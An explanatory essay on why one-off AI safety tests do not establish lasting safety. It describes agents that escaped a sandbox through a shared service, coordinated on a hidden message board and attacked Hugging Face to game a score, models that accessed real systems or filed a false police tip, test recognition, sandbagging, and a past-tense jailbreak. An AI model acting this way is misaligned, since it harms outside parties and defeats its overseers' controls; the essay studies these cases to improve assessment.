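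Such tools let researchers check a specific suspicion, as OpenAI's researchers did when they found the pattern behind emergent misalignment. They have been less successful as general detectors. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that features from a popular method did worse than a much simpler technique at spotting harmful requests. By the end of that year, the team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to more practical goals.

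In 2026, investigators still learned why AI systems misbehaved mostly by studying what the systems did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's inquiry into an attack by its own agents. OpenAI had access to all the models' weights, but its account of the causes relies on records of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote down. In November the company disclosed that another agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected that this behaviour was a side effect of training against prompt injection but was uncertain, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

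For most safety claims, a large model on its own is complex but bounded. Interpretability may yet let experts work out some of those claims from the weights. They can already do this for claims about clock arithmetic, but not for claims about whether an agent will leave other people's email alone.

### Safety outside the model

Even a complete understanding of a model's weights would not reveal where and how people will use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe is meaningless without specifying that use.

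Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project is due on Friday and that the details are attached. The harm is in the attachment, which the criminal doesn't have to show the model. A model that refused to write such messages would also have to refuse to write ordinary office emails. Filters that examine links and attachments can do better because they have the information the model lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model, at the places where criminals use its output.

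They make the same argument about disinformation. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards, so a model that never wrote a false sentence could still help.

They limit the claim mostly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, objects to blanket statements in either direction and says that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings.

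The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. How much a safety claim depends on conditions varies with the model. A network that can only sort photographs of welds will not help anyone write a phishing email, whatever its surroundings. The safety of a model that can write software, read websites and send messages depends far more on its surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore matters more as models become more capable, but so does what a model tends to do when its instructions set no limits.

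### Five deployments

The same five questions apply to any deployment: are its parts known, do they interact in a stable way, can anyone list the participants, can anyone list the uses, and does anyone control the whole?

| Deployment | Parts known? | Interactions stable? | Participants listed? | Uses listed? | Anyone in control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weld-inspection classifier | Yes | Yes, while the production line stays the same | Yes | Yes | The factory |
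| Public chatbot | To the developer | No | No | No | The developer controls the service, but not its users |
| Tool-using agent | Until somebody adds a tool | No | Not if it reads material from outside | Sometimes | Developer, customer and owners of the tools each control a part |
| Model with downloadable weights | The original, but not altered copies | No | No | No | Nobody |
| Population of agents | Perhaps each agent | No | Only if one operator runs them all | Sometimes | Only if one operator can stop them all |

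In the factory, a camera photographs each weld and the classifier passes or rejects it. Perhaps nobody can explain the classifier's weights, but an assessor can still test it because the photographs come from a stable source. If it catches every one of 3,000 cracked welds chosen at random from the line, the assessor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 cracked welds. That figure stops being reliable if the factory changes its steel or its lighting, but someone in the factory decides on those changes and can order another test.

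*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an essay on an engineer's blog, makes a similar point about a program that can only label pictures "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The system around the network allows no other output, however clever the network is. This is a good reason not to worry about the program escaping, but a short list of outputs doesn't limit how much harm a wrong one can do. The factory's classifier also has only two outputs, but a "pass" on a cracked pressure vessel could kill someone. The whole installation is close to a complicated system, with one part that assessors understand only through tests.

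A public chatbot is a complex system with unbounded uses, even though the network inside it may be just as frozen. Its developer can change the instructions for every user overnight and watch for abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that spotting a malicious account after hundreds of requests is far easier than judging each request alone. But the developer has no list of what people use the chatbot for, and users who are refused try other wordings and share the ones that work.

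An agent with tools is also exposed to prompt injection, so its participants include people who have never heard of the product. A company can restore part of the boundary by restricting the agent. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report, describes banks that limit how long their agents can run, deny them access to passwords and separate them from critical systems. An agent that can only read one database and draft a report for a clerk is much closer to the weld inspector than an agent with a browser and a company credit card is, even if both use the same model.

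When a developer releases a model's weights for download, the published file never changes, so in one respect it is the most stable of the five. But anyone can retrain a copy, remove its safeguards or connect it to new tools, and the developer can't monitor requests, suspend accounts or recall the file. How much danger this adds depends on the type of harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and others judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but substantial risk in sexual images made without consent. The judgement about software flaws may not last, because OpenAI expects open models to soon match the hacking ability its agents showed in July 2026.

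When several agents share an environment, testing each one separately leaves out their interactions, as the experiments with groups of language models showed. It isn't always obvious that a deployment belongs in this row. In July, OpenAI believed it was running many separate agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the company launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board that agents had set up inside an internal service that supplied software to every agent. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says its agents also took over part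 of the company's own research infrastructure.

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the shared service. In safety assessment terms, the boundary around each agent left out the service they all used. A test with one agent could have shown that the sandbox contained that agent and still missed what hundreds could do by pooling their discoveries.

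Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored their answers, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. In either case the agents wanted a better score, and the effort was useless because they were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't contain. Anyone predicting their behaviour would have had to know both their actual surroundings and what they wrongly believed about them.

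Afterwards OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of test, with and without the instructions and controlling software of its public chatbot. With them, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. This is striking support for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the weights were the same in both cases. It also shows why the number of agents matters. Suppose that each of 10,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something dangerous:

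- The chance that at least one does it is 63%.
- If each agent's chance is a hundred times smaller, the chance that at least one does it is 1%.

The agents in July were not independent. Once one had made a discovery, others could use it, so a single success could be enough.

Yet Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of misuse, that the model lacks the context to recognise harm, doesn't fit this case well. No person was misusing the agents. Several agents wrote that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised and then went ahead, while others refused to take part. How the model tends to act on the context it has was clearly part of the problem.

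The incident is poor evidence about ordinary products, because an internal research model with reduced safeguards did most of the damage. The agents also got in one another's way and argued over tactics, so the incident doesn't show that they formed a single mind with its own plan, as the word "swarm" might suggest. METR's figures are approximate, because its small team spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read much of the material.

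Some of the failures were familiar. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed that agents were sending each other messages and had forbidden internet access, but the people who responded to a related outage in July did not appreciate what this meant. The company also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

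### An open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of the runs. These six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different organisation. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the access.

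Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests. The models did not break out of anything. Anthropic calls this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and it is largely right. The misunderstanding explains why the connection was open, without any theory of complex systems. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

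Beyond the connection, nobody could have listed in advance who would be harmed by an ordinary mistake. One model published a malicious software package in a public library, which it mistook for part of the exercise. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely downloads new packages to check them, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. Neither Anthropic nor the model had that company in mind.

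The models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it, then reasoned that the suspicion was wrong. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, but they are a reason not to attribute the models' behaviour entirely to their surroundings.

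Six runs in 141,006 is not a reliable rate, partly because the first review missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. All four incidents came from tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, so they share a cause and are weak evidence of how often other environments leak. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that in tests inside the company's own sandbox tools, no model reached outside resources it was not supposed to, although models did exploit several configuration errors.

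### A false tip to the police

In October Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure. On 18 July one of its models had filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember someone who matched a description. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model then nine months old. CoinGape's *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Sent False Tip to Philadelphia Police* reports that the company was testing it on randomly selected websites.

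Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. A spam filter caught the fake tip, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found the case only in late September, and the police called the delay unacceptable. The company also reported that its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, and said the incidents had minimal real-world effect.

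The model used a public form as any visitor could. Anthropic could add forms to its list of forbidden actions, but a tester who picks websites at random can't know what the next one will let visitors do. It is easier to permit a few actions, such as reading and scrolling, and block the rest. This is ordinary engineering, and it works by removing some of the openness that made the test realistic.

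### 122 runs with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July with seven models, and had the developers' filters against hacking turned off to find out what the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer reviewing it. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

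Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, which left messages and materials in public that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, although AISI had set them up as separate tests, and we can't conclude from them that Mythos 5 misbehaves about a fifth of the time. In some runs, the instructions also wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

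AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox, which protected the institute's other computers. But staff were wrong about how agents would use the connection. They had opened it so that agents could download tools, and did not expect them to use it to approach strangers. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

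## Why passing an assessment once does not establish lasting safety

AISI's decision to leave the internet connection open may have been reasonable for the models it first applied to. It became a bad decision without anybody changing it, because the models changed. A safety assessment's result can go out of date in the same way.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards. Test scores often overstate how well a model does real work, but tests can also miss dangerous capabilities.

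The argument against relying on a single assessment explains why people should expect such a gap. It has three premises:

1. An assessor observes a system in some of the conditions it could meet and infers how it will behave in the rest.
2. The inference is justified only if there is good reason to think that the sample represents later use, that the system and its surroundings will stay the same in the ways that matter, and that the system behaves in use as it did in the test.
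3. With complex and unbounded systems, at least one of these conditions usually fails, or nobody can check it.

If the premises are true, a pass does not by itself justify relying on such a system indefinitely, though it doesn't follow that the system is unsafe. Someone who has never taken a driving test may never crash, but that later record could not have justified lending them a car on the first day.

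### What 10,000 clean runs show

Suppose a company tests a chatbot 10,000 times and sees no dangerous answer. If every answer has the same chance p of being dangerous, independently of the others, the chance of this clean record is:

(1 − p)^10,000

Suppose a company tests a chatbot 10,000 times and sees no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers were above about 3 in 10,000, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one, so statisticians call 3 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But if people use the chatbot 10 million times a day, a rate at that bound would mean 3,000 dangerous answers a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the company would need 30 million test runs with no dangerous answers.

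The MAX 10's test flights had the same limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take, on average, to see a single failure in a flight control system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would take more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000.

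Removing faults as they appear helps less and less over time. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that for a military-style command and control program, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold, because the most frequent faults were found and removed first. The paper also cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. The owner of one copy can ignore such a fault, but if a million copies run continuously, it will cause an error in one of them about every two days.

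According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also accepts that it is very difficult to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

This much testing is more practical for AI than it looks. Butler and Finelli found an exception for programs that act rarely and take little time to test. If a program acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to about 16 months. Chatbots can also be tested quickly because a developer can run thousands of identical copies at once, and a large company can afford to run 30 million conversations.

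Deciding which answers were dangerous is harder. At two minutes each, people would need a million hours to read them all, so developers use other AI models as judges. Business Standard reports that Anthropic warned about such judges in a paper on the gaps in safety evaluations, published on 13 November 2026. An AI judge may miss harmful information, or rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning. If the judge detects only half of the dangerous answers, the bound after 10,000 apparently clean runs doubles.

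### Uses nobody sampled

The tests may also leave out some kinds of use altogether. Suppose that 1% of real conversations are in languages that none of the testers speak. A clean record in other languages says nothing about these conversations, and in the worst case every one of them contains a dangerous answer. The bound on the overall rate is then:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0003 = about 1.03%

That allows for roughly 103,000 dangerous answers a day. The evidence is also weaker if the runs repeat each other. If the 10,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios, each worded in 100 ways, and the wording never affects the outcome, the company has effectively run only 100 tests.

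| 10,000 runs with no dangerous answer noticed | 95% upper bound | Dangerous answers allowed per day, at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, representative and judged correctly | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| The judge notices only half of the dangerous answers | 0.06% | 6,000 |
| 1% of real uses are of a kind never sampled | 1.03% | 103,000 |
| Only 100 independent scenarios | 3% | 295,000 |

Before a model's release, testers can't draw a random sample of its real uses, because there are none yet. Random sampling lets pollsters learn a good deal about millions of people by questioning about a thousand. If testers could draw 10,000 conversations at random from real use, the chance of missing a kind of conversation that makes up 1% of the total would be effectively zero. Instead, developers have to rely on guesses and on records from earlier products, and people may choose the new model precisely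 for tasks that the old one couldn't do.

Most pre-release tests are not meant to be random samples. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a system will fail. Red teamers look for the worst cases, which is a good way to find faults but gives no failure rate unless someone also knows how common those cases are in ordinary use.

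A model that passes very hard tests may still fail on a question that looks easy. A bridge that holds 60 tonnes can be trusted to hold 40, because the heavier load is clearly the harder test. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually fails because of a particular, non-obvious combination of events, and seldom because of too much of any one kind of stress.

Different people can also get very different results from the same model. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of one user's questions were of the easier kind and nine-tenths of another's were of the harder kind, the model would fail the first user about 13% of the time and the second about 41%, and a published average would be wrong for both.

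Anthropic's November paper adds that many safety tests consist of a single prompt, but the danger may only appear over a conversation. In its example, a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and gradually steers the conversation towards instructions for a romance scam. Each question might look harmless on its own. The paper also criticises tests that count refusals, because a model that refuses to discuss suicide gets a perfect score, even though a suicidal person may need sympathy and directions to human help. Running such a test more times would make the score more precise, but it would still not show whether the response helps the person.

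### The system changes

A model's abilities depend partly on its harness, the software that passes it information, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. In September 2026 the organisation ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. The standard harness let the model choose what notes to keep. The other also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other.

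Both tests used the same model, and the better result cost less. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even with its reasoning switched off. That was 34 points higher than its score with the standard harness at maximum reasoning.

Playing games is not dangerous, but assessors use similar scores to decide whether a model could, for example, attack a company's network. An assessor who had tried only the standard harness would have badly underestimated Astra. Testing with the best harness available is the obvious precaution, but it shows only what the model can do with today's software, and somebody may write better software next year.

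Besides the harness, Zhao's list of things that can change includes the weights, the standing instructions, the documents a system can look up, its filters, and the rules that determine which model answers a request. Some of these changes have surprising effects. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed. GPT-4o's answers to unrelated questions also got worse after it was trained on insecure code.

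Such changes can be hard to interpret. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-4 a list of numbers and asked whether each was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time, and the June version 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that every number on the list was prime. The March version had nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime", and neither was much good at telling the difference. The scores therefore reflected a change in GPT-4's usual answer rather than a collapse in its ability, but anyone who relied on its answers in March would still have got mostly opposite answers in June.

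Testing every new version is sensible, but developers who do so accept that the old assessment has expired. If an update is small, it is still hard to show that the new version is as safe as the old one. Engineers can often show that a redesigned valve is at least as good as the one it replaces, but Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, or of how much a difference between them should matter. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

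A developer's record of safe releases is only weak evidence that its next release will be safe. If all n previous releases were safe and we know nothing else, a standard formula gives the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being safe. After ten safe releases, this is 11/12, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini consider the formula optimistic, since it treats every release as a fresh attempt at the same task. A developer can justify more confidence by explaining why its method works, but the added confidence then comes from the explanation rather than the record.

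### The surroundings change

A system can fail in new surroundings without having changed. The guidance program that shut down on the first Ariane 5 had flown successfully on Ariane 4 for years. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, which produced a number too large for the program to store. The earlier flights were sound evidence only about how the program performed on Ariane 4.

Users also change, and they can learn from one another. Bengio and colleagues note that putting a harmful request in the past tense is sometimes enough to get around a model's safety training. In 2024 Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion tried this on GPT-4o. The model complied with 1% of their harmful requests when they asked directly. It complied with 88% when they made up to 20 attempts to rephrase each request in the past tense, for example by asking how people used to make petrol bombs.

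The failure rate, which the earlier calculation treated as fixed, can rise after the test even if the system stays the same, because users can change how they word their requests. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past a chatbot's safeguards. If 100 people each try 1,000 wordings, they will find about ten that work, and can publish them. Anyone who copies one will succeed nearly every time.

Other systems may also come to depend on the one that passed. For example, a hospital might use a model to summarise letters, and one summary in 10,000 might leave out an allergy. While doctors still read the letters, they would catch most omissions. If the hospital then connected the summaries to its prescribing software, an omission could kill someone, even though the error rate had not changed. Such dependence also makes repairs harder. Bengio and colleagues warn that fixing a model after release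 can disrupt the services that rely on it.

Adaptation can also make people safer. Users may learn which answers to check, and defenders can block an attack's wording once they have seen it. According to Bengio and colleagues, attacks on AI safeguards have become less successful but still work fairly often. An old result may therefore be too pessimistic. An assessor cannot tell from the original test whether risk has since risen or fallen.

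### When a system recognises the test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only when it detected a test. The laboratory measurements were correct, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions from some of the cars as they were driven on the road.

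Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training text includes many of them. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

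A model's ability to recognise tests is a problem for assessors only if it affects the model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models also took fewer covert actions when they classified the situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, and the researchers could not say how much.

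In the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The problem has persisted, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models.

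Suppose a chatbot recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in them. Only 2,000 of 10,000 clean runs then provide evidence about real use, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000. If the chatbot recognises every test, none of the runs provide such evidence. The assessor can't easily tell how many tests the chatbot recognised, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

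Models can also perform below their ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues say experimenters have observed this. Sandbagging would affect assessments that rely on a model's failure to do something dangerous.

An assessor who wants to carry a result over from tests to real use needs some evidence that the model behaves similarly in both, and for recent models this evidence is weak. But suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. A model that believes it is in a simulated hacking exercise may attack more freely than it would if it thought the target was real, which would make the test too pessimistic. The figures for voiced suspicion also don't measure how much behaviour changes.

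### Would the argument condemn bridges too?

Every assessment covers only a sample of conditions, and every product eventually ages or gets a new owner. If the argument implied that nobody should rely on a past test, it would be flawed, because it would also rule out relying on past tests of bridges and lifts.

The difference is in the third premise. Engineers can check most of the conditions for a bridge. They know which changes matter, such as heavier lorries and rust, and can inspect for them. They can also build in a safety margin. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a structure able to withstand unusual stress should be dependable under normal stress, because its response changes gradually as the load increases. Software often lacks this continuity. Zhao cites experiments by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's formatting, but not its meaning, altered a Llama model's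 accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That was a small model from 2023, and newer ones may be steadier, but an assessor would have to show this before relying on a margin.

Some AI systems are more like the bridge, including the factory's weld classifier as long as the production line stays the same. The classifier also has no opportunity to behave differently under test. The argument is therefore weak for the classifier but strong for a public chatbot whose developer changes it every few weeks.

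### Claims that can last longer

Some conclusions depend on fewer of the conditions, most clearly when a system lacks the means to cause a particular harm. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. This argument doesn't require predicting what the operators will do. They consider it much stronger than an argument that an explosion is possible but very unlikely.

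AI developers use a similar argument when they say that a model is too weak to help someone make a biological weapon. If it is too weak, users' intentions and ingenuity matter much less. But the reactor's limitation follows from physics, while the evidence for the model's limitation is usually that testers tried to get help from it and failed. The testers may have used a poor harness, or the model may have been sandbagging. The argument is more convincing if the testers also trained the model on the task, gave it good tools and still found it far below the level required. Even then, someone who downloads the weights can train it further.

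Developers are also losing the ability to make this argument about their best models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies have to argue instead that their safeguards will hold, an argument that depends much more on what users do.

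A formal proof can also last, since it covers every input that meets its assumptions. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists theorems that limit what anyone can prove. One of them, Rice's theorem, says that no general procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The paper concludes that such results rule out 100% guarantees of security. That conclusion is too strong for particular programs, because Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a mathematician from proving that a specific sorting program works.

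Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. Progress since then includes CompCert, a compiler whose core has a formal proof. In a 2011 study, Xuejun Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to look for errors in it. They found some in the parts without a proof but none in the core, although every other compiler they tested had errors in the equivalent part.

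Proofs about neural networks have so far covered much smaller targets. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with about 300 artificial neurons. One property was that the network would never report "no conflict" when the aircraft were in certain dangerous positions. Such a proof holds as long as the network doesn't change, but it applies only to the numbers that enter the network. If a sensor misreports the other aircraft's position, the aircraft may still collide even though the proof holds. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model will not help with a crime, partly because nobody can define "help with a crime" as precisely as an aircraft's position.

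An enforced limit on use is often more practical than a proof. If an agent's account allows it to read a database but not change it, the agent can't delete the records, even if the company installs a different model. This depends on the database's permissions, which are simpler than the model and change less often. Somebody still has to assess the limit, and even a tested limit can fail. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but agents got out through a service they shared. The limit also doesn't prevent other kinds of harm, such as an agent summarising a patient's record wrongly.

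### Failed assessments

A single failure shows that a system can behave dangerously, which a pass cannot rule out. If one of the 10,000 runs had produced a dangerous answer, the upper bound on the failure rate would have risen only from about 3 to about 5 in 10,000, but nobody could still claim that the chatbot never gives such answers. Likewise, one escape from a sandbox shows that a model can escape from that sandbox.

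A failure counts as evidence only if it is real. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been given impossible tasks, and an assessor might reasonably ask whether they would have behaved as badly with ordinary ones. Developers can also fix what the test revealed, but until they have done so and tested the result, the failure is a good reason to expect similar ones. Changes in a system's surroundings weaken this evidence less than they weaken a pass, because one set of conditions in which something happens is enough to show that it can happen.

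### How strong a conclusion the premises allow

A pass supports only a claim of the form P(v, c), with a margin of error that depends on how many of the runs were independent, correctly judged and indistinguishable from real use. Extending the claim to next year's version or to new users requires a further argument. That argument may take only a paragraph for a factory's weld inspector, but usually nobody can make it for a general-purpose agent without new evidence.

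Zhao gives a hypothetical example of a suitably limited claim. A company that uses a chatbot for billing disputes will accept a particular version only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures, such as revealing private account details, is below 2.5% per conversation. If the tests are independent and representative, 119 conversations without a serious failure would be enough. The decision applies to the company's own customers, for a stated period, and only while changes to the service stay within stated limits.

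## Methods for assessing complex and unbounded systems

The billing company can rely on its result only while its chatbot and its customers stay within the limits it wrote down. Someone has to keep them within those limits and notice when they drift. Engineers have methods for both, most of them older than language models.

An invented example helps to compare these methods. A small manufacturer gives an AI assistant access to its e-mail, order records and bank account. The assistant reads each invoice, matches it to an order and pays it. It handles about 400 invoices a month, which used to take up most of a clerk's time. Anyone can send it an invoice, and because it runs on a large language model, nobody can work out from the weights what it will do with a strange one.

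### Restricting the system

The bluntest method is to remove whatever makes the system hard to assess. If the assistant can only draft payments and the clerk sends them, it cannot move money by itself, even if an e-mail instructs it to. If it reads only invoices that suppliers upload after logging in, strangers can no longer send it text. For each restriction, a technician can check a permission or a password requirement in an afternoon, so assessors don't have to predict how the model would behave.

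Bloomfield and Rushby suggest considering, before designing a system, whether its environment or task can be simplified. An autonomous shuttle bus running on its own track, for example, would not need sophisticated AI to recognise cars and pedestrians. For language models, they see an advantage in applications that supply the text to work on, such as a document to summarise. The model may still misread the document, but it has less opportunity to make things up.

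OpenAI has applied the method to its own research, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should currently train their most advanced models without live internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays.

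The drawback for the manufacturer would be different. A clerk who has to send 400 payments a month does less typing but keeps most of the responsibility, and after a few weeks of correct drafts she may stop reading them. Somebody will then propose letting the assistant send small payments itself. That may be sensible, but it changes the conditions of the original assessment and needs its own argument.

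### A simple guard around an untrusted part

Bloomfield and Rushby's main proposal is to let the AI act freely unless a simpler component, a guard, finds an action unsafe. The guard checks actions while the system is running and overrides the unsafe ones. The dependability perspective demands near-complete understanding, but with this design assessors need that understanding only of the guard.

The clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. AI can fly it in any way within that block, because a conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft reaches the edge and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. An industry guideline for unmanned aircraft endorses this kind of design.

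The manufacturer could build a guard for payments in four steps:

1. It names the harm to prevent, which is money going to somebody it doesn't owe.
2. It finds a check that needs no AI. The bank's software compares the destination with a list of approved accounts, and the amount with limits of £2,000 per payment and £10,000 per day.
3. It decides what happens to a payment that fails the check. The bank holds it until the clerk approves or rejects it.
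4. It closes the ways around the check. Changing the list or the limits takes two members of staff, and the assistant can do neither.

A tester can try every branch of these rules in a morning. However badly the assistant behaves, without the clerk's approval it can send at most £10,000 a day, and only to suppliers the company already knows. If 8% of invoices are too large or come from new suppliers, the clerk handles 32 a month instead of 400. A limit of £500 would reduce the possible loss, but she might have to handle half the invoices.

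The guard doesn't stop the assistant from paying an approved supplier twice or failing to pay one. It also fails if a fraudster persuades two employees to change a supplier's account number.

Payments are easy to guard because the bank's software holds the exact destination of the money. A driverless car's guard has to identify what is on the road, which usually takes AI. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose main system recognises a cardboard box ahead and prepares to drive over it, while a simple backup detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. Simple guards also fail to prevent some accidents. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

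A guard with its own AI can act more gently, but it can fail in the same ways as the system it guards. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each change prevented it from predicting her path.

Nuclear plants avoid part of the difficulty by using three layers. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer, which is useful because they are disruptive and expensive. Similarly, a second AI system in the car could change lanes to avoid the box, leaving the emergency brake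 for the rare cases when both AI systems fail.

Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to justify a stronger claim for the extra layer by multiplying the failure rates of the two AI systems, because some situations are hard to interpret and both systems may get them wrong.

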